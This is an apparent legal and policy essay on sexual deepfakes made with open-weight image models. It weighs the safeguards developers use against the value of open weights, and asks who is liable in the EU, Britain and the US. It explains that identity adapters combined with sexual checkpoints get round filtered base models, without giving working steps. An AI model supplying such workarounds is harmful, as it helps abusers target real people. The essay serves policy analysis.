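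That benefit lasts only until another developer releases an equally good model without the safeguard. Black Forest Labs' own comparison suggests that users already have such alternatives, since several popular competitors failed its tests far more often. One company's safeguards therefore help most when its model is clearly ahead, and they would help much more if the few other developers of leading models adopted them too. Skilled users will get around them in either case. Safeguards are most likely to stop people who would use the first tool they found, and evidence from 4chan and Hugging Face's image editors suggests that these users often target people they know.

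### The costs of restriction and the case for open weights

A nude picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented to it. In *Position: AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out that tools for detecting AI-made pictures can't distinguish an artist's nude self-portrait from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) if both come from a model. They warn that such tools could censor legitimate expression and still miss real photographs shared without consent. In 39 highly cited papers on defences against deepfakes, they found no defence designed specifically for NCII.

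The same problem applies to a base model that can't produce nudity. Artists have painted nudes for centuries, and several of the requests *TEA* uses to demonstrate removing nudity are for paintings or sketches. Adults may also want to make sexual images of invented people or themselves. Kamachee and colleagues accept that consensual and non-consensual images require nearly the same abilities, so a developer can't remove one and leave the other intact. In some countries the law would probably protect the consensual kind as free expression.

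A broader filter prevents more abuse but makes the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed all pictures of people from the training data. The resulting model couldn't produce NCII because it couldn't draw people, and few users would want a general image model with that restriction. Filtering out only sexual images limits the model much less, but it may still make the model worse at drawing people in other images, as complaints about Stable Diffusion 2 suggest.

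Precautions also cost money. Large companies can pay for outside testing and run a model on their own servers for months before publishing it. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be too burdensome for universities and small developers. A law requiring staged release could leave image generation to the largest firms.

Open weights have substantial benefits. Bengio and colleagues list access, transparency and reproducible research. Black Forest Labs adds competition, and says that models its founders helped create have been downloaded more than 400 million times. Open weights also help safety research. Li and colleagues needed a model whose weights they could change freely to show that immunization fails. Kamachee and colleagues value open models for spreading power more widely, and do not argue for banning them.

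Few of these benefits require a model that can make sexual images as soon as someone downloads it. A company designing packaging, or a researcher studying how a model represents colour, loses little if the developer carefully filters out pornography. Filtering mainly hinders adults who make lawful sexual content and artists who work with nudes. They could still fine-tune the model for their purposes, but so could people who make NCII.

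## Who is legally responsible: the European ban, Britain and the United States

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image model after filtering pornography out of the training data. A man trains an adapter for it on twenty photographs from a former colleague's social media account. He uploads the adapter to a hub under her first name, with three clothed portraits as samples and no mention of sex. A stranger downloads it, loads it at home with a second adapter, made for sexual content, makes sexual images of her, and posts some of them on a forum.

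The woman in this invented case might hold the developer, the uploader, the hub and the person who made the images responsible. Posting the images can be a crime in Britain and the United States and, increasingly, across Europe. The law varies more on whether making them in private is an offence, and on what the developer, the uploader and the hub owe her. Much of this law is very new. The European ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026, and a similar law in Minnesota is on hold while a court considers an appeal.

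### What the European ban covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 originally contained no rule against nudification. Lawmakers added one through an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council of national governments on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

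The European ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. The supplier of a general image tool can also break it if the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

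The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, exclude cartoons, invented people and pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. A tool that only puts women in bikinis therefore falls outside the ban. Under another exclusion, a system doesn't count as manipulating material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the sexual activity shown. Read literally, this might excuse a tool that puts a woman's face on an existing pornographic picture. But the recitals give the examples of changing the background, adding text and adjusting the brightness, which suggest a narrower meaning.

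Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A small firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000. National authorities can also withdraw a product from the European market (Euronews, 2026), but this would not affect weights that people had already downloaded. Some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia.

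### Weights or finished systems

The ban applies to AI systems, and weights alone are probably not a system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act's scope provisions list "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" separately. According to a recital in the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On this reading, a company that publishes only weights supplies a model, and whoever builds an image editor around them supplies the system.

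But under the amendment's recitals, authorities should consider a system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)" when judging how a provider should respond to misuse. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases. Many developers publish the weights with code that turns a prompt into a picture, and that package looks much more like a system than the weights alone. An identity adapter looks less like one, because it can't produce anything without a base model. The ban is too new for any court to have settled these points.

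If a release does count as a system, a free licence doesn't exempt it from the ban. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do apply to weights, but most concern documentation, such as the public summary of training data that Black Forest Labs published for FLUX 3. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that text-to-image models can fall under these rules if their training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties if they earn no money from the model and publish its weights, design and usage information, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

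The same guidelines say that someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adapter makers will not come close to that threshold, because a home computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than ten years to perform a third of 10²³.

### What a developer must do about foreseeable misuse

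The European Union's examples of safeguards for releases covered by the ban include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and responding to reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. Of these examples, only data cleaning and refusal training have effects that carry over to downloaded weights.

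Safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Switching off the safety filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion is unlikely to count as a significant modification. Fine-tuning a model on pornography is more likely to count, because it changes the weights and requires new data. Loading an adapter that somebody else trained is harder to classify, because the person making the images did none of the substantial work of training it.

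The hypothetical developer could argue that the law applies to the system as released, not as later changed by two strangers' adapters. That is probably the better reading, since the test refers to the system's own design, training and capabilities. This argument wouldn't protect someone who published an app with both adapters already loaded, because that person would be supplying the combined system.

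Hub records could help an authority prove that misuse was foreseeable. After Kamachee and colleagues' count of sexual derivatives on Civitai, a company that releases a model like the first Stable Diffusion can't plausibly claim that sexual fine-tunes surprised it. But many of those derivatives depict invented people, and the ban concerns identifiable ones. The AI Forensics audit is closer to the legal test, because the image editors that complied with its requests needed no modification. An authority would still have to repeat the requests to show that the outcome is reproducible, and check what safeguards the finished editor added.

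### The uploader and the image maker in Europe

The ban may not apply to either of the private individuals in the example, because the AI Act defines placing a product on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can qualify, so a company that gives away weights to promote its paid services is covered. A hobbyist who uploads one adapter and earns nothing probably isn't, but someone who makes adapters to order for money might be.

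The ban on using a system applies to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The stranger who made the images at home would not be covered unless he sold them. Criminal law is more likely to apply to him. A 2024 European directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, creating sexually explicit images of someone without consent and then publishing them, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Countries can also criminalise making such images without publishing them, but the directive doesn't require it.

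Data-protection law offers the woman a stronger claim against the uploader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely household activities, but that exemption does not cover publishing a file to the whole internet. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model designed to reproduce information about a particular person contains personal data. Its example was a voice model, but an identity adapter does the same with a face. The uploader would therefore need a lawful basis for publishing the adapter, and would struggle to find one without her consent. She could demand its deletion even if every sample picture was innocent. National rights to one's own image may also help her, and the recitals to the nudification ban leave those remedies intact.

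The hub's page could be enough for a claim of this kind. Her name, the portraits and any description of where the photographs came from would help show that the model depicts her, and she would not have to prove a sexual purpose. Proving that purpose matters under the nudification ban, where the title, the training captions or a recommendation to use a particular pornographic checkpoint would be much more useful than knowing which models the file was derived from.

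### The hub's duties under the Digital Services Act

A hub that only stores an uploader's file is usually not the one placing it on the market, so its main duties come from the Digital Services Act of 2022. This law protects a host from liability for users' illegal content as long as the host acts quickly once it learns of it. Hosts don't have to monitor everything people upload. If they choose to look for illegal material, for example by comparing files with a list of hashes, they don't lose the protection just for looking.

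The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks European or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. This can include a model file if publishing the file is unlawful. The woman in the example can send the hub a notice that gives the page's address and explains why the adapter is illegal. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from her notice without a detailed legal examination, the host legally counts as knowing about it and must act or risk liability.

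This standard is easier for her to meet than Civitai's former one, which asked for evidence that a model had made the offending image. The host may still doubt that she is the person shown or that the uploader lacked permission, so she should address both in the notice.

Platforms above a certain size must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A log of earlier removals from the same account, such as those Hugging Face made in July 2025, would be good evidence that the platform had a duty to suspend the user.

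Civitai's flag for real people would be weaker evidence because it doesn't distinguish unlawful models from lawful ones. A dated report from the person depicted, followed by weeks of continued downloads, would show knowledge far more directly.

The nudification ban clearly covers working systems, and a Space that edits images is one. Under the recitals, providers who keep control of a system through a web interface could be expected to follow up on misuse and report it. Hugging Face runs the servers and the Space's creator writes the code, so the authorities now considering the French referral may have to decide whether Hugging Face or the creator is the provider.

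### Britain: making images and supplying tools

The image maker's position is clearer in England and Wales, where creating the images is an offence even if he never shares them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, these offences came into force in early February 2026, after the controversy over Grok. Someone who posted a photograph on a forum and asked strangers to undress the person in it could therefore commit an offence even if nobody replied. Older offences cover sharing the images and threatening to share them.

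Parliament then made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, under *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 15 October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for police on the new offences.

The Act's words "for use as" suggest that prosecutors must connect a tool with generating these images, not just show that it can generate them. This matters for open models because, if capability were enough, the offence would cover almost any general image model that could draw a naked body. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering any tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" these images. Under the Act's wording, a dedicated nudification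 app is clearly covered, while a base model that its developer had filtered and tested for safety should be outside the offence.

The case against an uploader depends on evidence of purpose. The factsheet's term "facilitate" fits an adapter well, because the adapter supplies the likeness and another file supplies the nudity. But an adapter with three clothed portraits and no sexual description could equally be meant for a harmless use, such as making birthday cards. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if the captions left in the file mentioned nudity, or if the same account had uploaded dozens of women with instructions for combining them with pornographic checkpoints, like those that Transformer found on Hugging Face.

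Different provisions would apply if the person depicted were a child. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has a separate section on child sexual abuse image-generators in England and Wales, but that section was not yet in force in late August 2026.

The Act requires platforms to take down reported non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. It also provides for a registry that would give internet companies information about such images. Both measures concern images, so a hub could comply by deleting a sexual sample picture while still offering the adapter.

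The Online Safety Act of 2023 may go further. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people will use their services to commit or facilitate "priority" offences. In January 2026 the government said it intended to add creating and requesting NCII to that list, according to the ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). A hub would then have a reason to assess the adapters themselves, since they help people commit the offence of creating an image. The hub's own tags, flags and abuse reports would show whether it had done the assessment honestly. Some companies may prefer to block visitors from Britain, as Civitai did in July 2025, citing the burden of the Act.

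### The United States: is a model file an image?

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publication. The stranger in the example could commit a federal crime by posting the images on the forum, but not by making them and keeping them on his computer. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host material from users have had to remove reported images within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

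Whether the Act could apply to the adapter depends on the meaning of "visual depiction", which the Act borrows from the federal law on child pornography. That definition is broad and includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". An adapter is stored data, and with a base model and a prompt it helps produce images of the woman.

That argument will probably fail. A compressed photograph contains a particular picture that any suitable program can recover, but an adapter contains none of the pictures that someone might later make with it. Those also depend on the base model, the prompt and the random starting noise. The Act defines an AI-made "digital forgery" as something that a reasonable person viewing it couldn't distinguish from an authentic picture, and nobody can view an adapter that way. Courts also tend to read criminal laws narrowly. The woman could therefore use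 the Act to have sexual images removed from the forum and the model's page, but not to have the model itself removed.

She might sue the uploader under state privacy law for appropriating her likeness, although the rules vary and some require commercial use. The federal Act gives her no claim against him for training the adapter or against the developer for releasing the base model.

### Section 230 and the American hub

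Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims that would treat them as the publisher of content someone else provided. The uploader provided the adapter, so the hub has a strong defence. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

Since a federal appeals court's 1997 decision in *Zeran v. America Online*, most American courts have held that a site keeps its protection even after someone tells it about unlawful content. A dated report that could make a hub liable in Europe may therefore not help in an American lawsuit, though it would still start the 48-hour deadline for images.

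A plaintiff would do better to look for evidence that the hub helped create the content. A site loses Section 230's protection for content it is partly responsible for developing, and many courts ask whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A general search box wouldn't meet that test. Civitai's bounties are a more promising target because they let users pay for a model of a named person, but the company could reply that users wrote the requests and other users fulfilled them. Hugging Face's servers help produce the pictures made in its Spaces, and the courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects a company when its own computers generate the content.

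The law helps the developer less, because the weights it publishes are its own material. It would have to rely on ordinary defences, such as that it took reasonable care or that strangers caused the harm.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, in force from 1 August 2026, comes closest among American statutes to addressing these questions. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software or other service from allowing a user to "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. Because it covers downloading, the law could apply to hubs and developers as well as apps.

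An exemption may exclude most of them from the ban, which doesn't apply if a tool requires the user's technical skill. The statute defines this as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in controlling the output. Someone who trains an adapter and tunes its settings has a good claim to have used such skill, but someone who uploads a photograph to a Space and types one sentence does not. The stranger in the example, who loaded two ready-made files, falls somewhere between them, so the developer's liability could depend on how easy other people had made the task.

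The statute also defines nudifying by comparison with an "original unaltered image". That definition fits a tool that edits one photograph to undress the person in it. An identity adapter is trained on many photographs and then generates a new picture, so a court would have to decide whether any of those photographs counts as the original.

Unlike the European ban, the Minnesota law has no defence for reasonable safeguards. The state also doesn't have to prove that the company knew what a user was doing. The civil penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. In Wei and colleagues' data, models of real people on Civitai had been downloaded 582 times on average. If each of those downloads were a violation, the maximum penalty for a single model would be $291 million. A hub's download count couldn't prove those violations, because it doesn't show who downloaded the file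 to nudify someone or whether they had any connection with Minnesota. The law leaves Section 230 intact, so a hub could still raise it as a defence.

xAI sued to stop the law days before it took effect, arguing that it is an overbroad restriction on speech that violates the First Amendment. The federal Justice Department supported the company, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports. District Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September, calling the state's choice to target AI tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". His main reasons, however, were that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a summary of the case.

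On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put Minnesota's law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the court issued a single sentence without giving reasons, so the order is little guide to how it will eventually rule. The case concerns Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, so even a final victory for Minnesota might leave it unclear how the law applies to downloadable weights. xAI has also begun suing users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent.

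California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, extends civil liability to those who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid, the making or disclosure of such material. A hub's record of earlier complaints would be central to such a claim as evidence of what it knew, though the hub would again invoke Section 230.

### Turning a model page into evidence

Researchers have worked mostly from public pages, but courts and police can also demand a hub's private records. These may include the uploader's email address, payment details and internet addresses, along with a log of which accounts downloaded a file. Such records could connect an account name with a person, which the public record can't do. They can also be lost over time, so the woman's lawyer should ask the hub to preserve them before asking it to delete the adapter.

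The uploader can edit or remove the page at any time. A dated copy made by someone with no stake in the case, together with the file's hash, would show what the page contained and which file it offered. Wagner and Cetinic's records of Civitai, made before the ban, could provide this evidence for models that have since disappeared.

Linking a user to an adapter is easier than linking the adapter to a particular image. A download log shows only that the user's account fetched the file. A hash in the image's original metadata may match the adapter, but anyone can remove or alter metadata. Files on the user's computer would usually be better evidence. An automatic guess that the image came from Stable Diffusion or Flux would add almost nothing, since millions of people have access to both.

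### Should a developer answer for strangers' derivatives?

Kamachee and colleagues regard developers as one of the few bottlenecks in the supply chain, which is the practical case for making them liable. The uploader and the image maker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The developer is easy to find, profits from wide adoption, and can take precautions before release that nobody else can take afterwards. Without liability, it loses little by skipping those precautions. Developers of open video models have reported so few precautions that voluntary effort is evidently not enough.

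On the other hand, the developer in the example did not choose the woman, collect her photographs or make the images. Two strangers supplied the likeness and the nudity, and at least one of them acted unlawfully under most of the laws above. Makers of cameras and photo-editing software generally aren't liable for what customers do with them. Developers also can't prevent every derivative, since fine-tuning can undo current safeguards in minutes. If they were liable for every derivative regardless of the care they took, filtering would reduce their legal risk only slightly, and many would stop publishing weights. Universities and small companies would probably stop first, because they can't spread the risk over a large business.

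Liability for carelessness avoids part of this problem. American courts often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a drifting barge: it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent. For a release, this becomes

B < (N₀ − N₁) × L

where B is the full cost of the safeguard, including any loss to lawful users, N₀ and N₁ are the expected numbers of victims without it and with it, and L is the average harm to each. Suppose that filtering would reduce the number of victims from 1,000 to 900, that each suffers harm worth $20,000, and that filtering costs $1.5 million in total. It would prevent $2 million of harm, so a careful company would filter even though nine in ten of the abusers would get round it.

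The same numbers show why victims would find it hard to win a lawsuit. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her own injury. The chance is 10%, so each of the 1,000 victims could lose, even though the company was careless towards them as a group. Tracing would not solve this, because it might prove that the images came from a derivative of the company's model, but not that the image maker would have given up if the model had been safer.

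A regulator can avoid the difficulty by checking safeguards directly and fining companies for inadequate ones, without waiting for a victim to prove causation. The European approach therefore suits base developers better than automatic liability for every derivative or complete immunity. It would work better if the rules clearly covered weights and the required tests included the simple fine-tuning that abusers are known to use. A developer who had passed such tests should not be liable merely because a stranger later trained an adapter. Someone who publishes an adapter of a private person without her consent is much more closely connected to the harm, as is a hub that keeps offering it after she has complained.

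As the law stood in early December 2026, the four parties in the example owed the following:

| | European Union | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Reasonable safeguards if the release counts as an AI system; documentation if the model counts as general-purpose | No offence unless it made or supplied the model for use as an intimate image generator | No federal duty to limit what the model can make; possible negligence claims; Minnesota's ban on hold |
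| Uploader of the identity adapter | A lawful basis under the GDPR, in practice usually her consent; the nudification ban probably misses a hobbyist | An offence if he made or supplied it for use as an intimate image generator | No federal offence for the adapter alone; possible privacy claims under state law |
| Hub | Prompt action once it knows the file is illegal; no general duty to monitor | Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours; duties to reduce the risk of priority offences | Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours; Section 230 blocks most civil claims over users' models |
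| Image maker | National criminal law; publishing seriously harmful images must be an offence by June 2027 | A crime to create the images, even in private, or to share them | A federal crime to publish them; rules on private making depend on the state |
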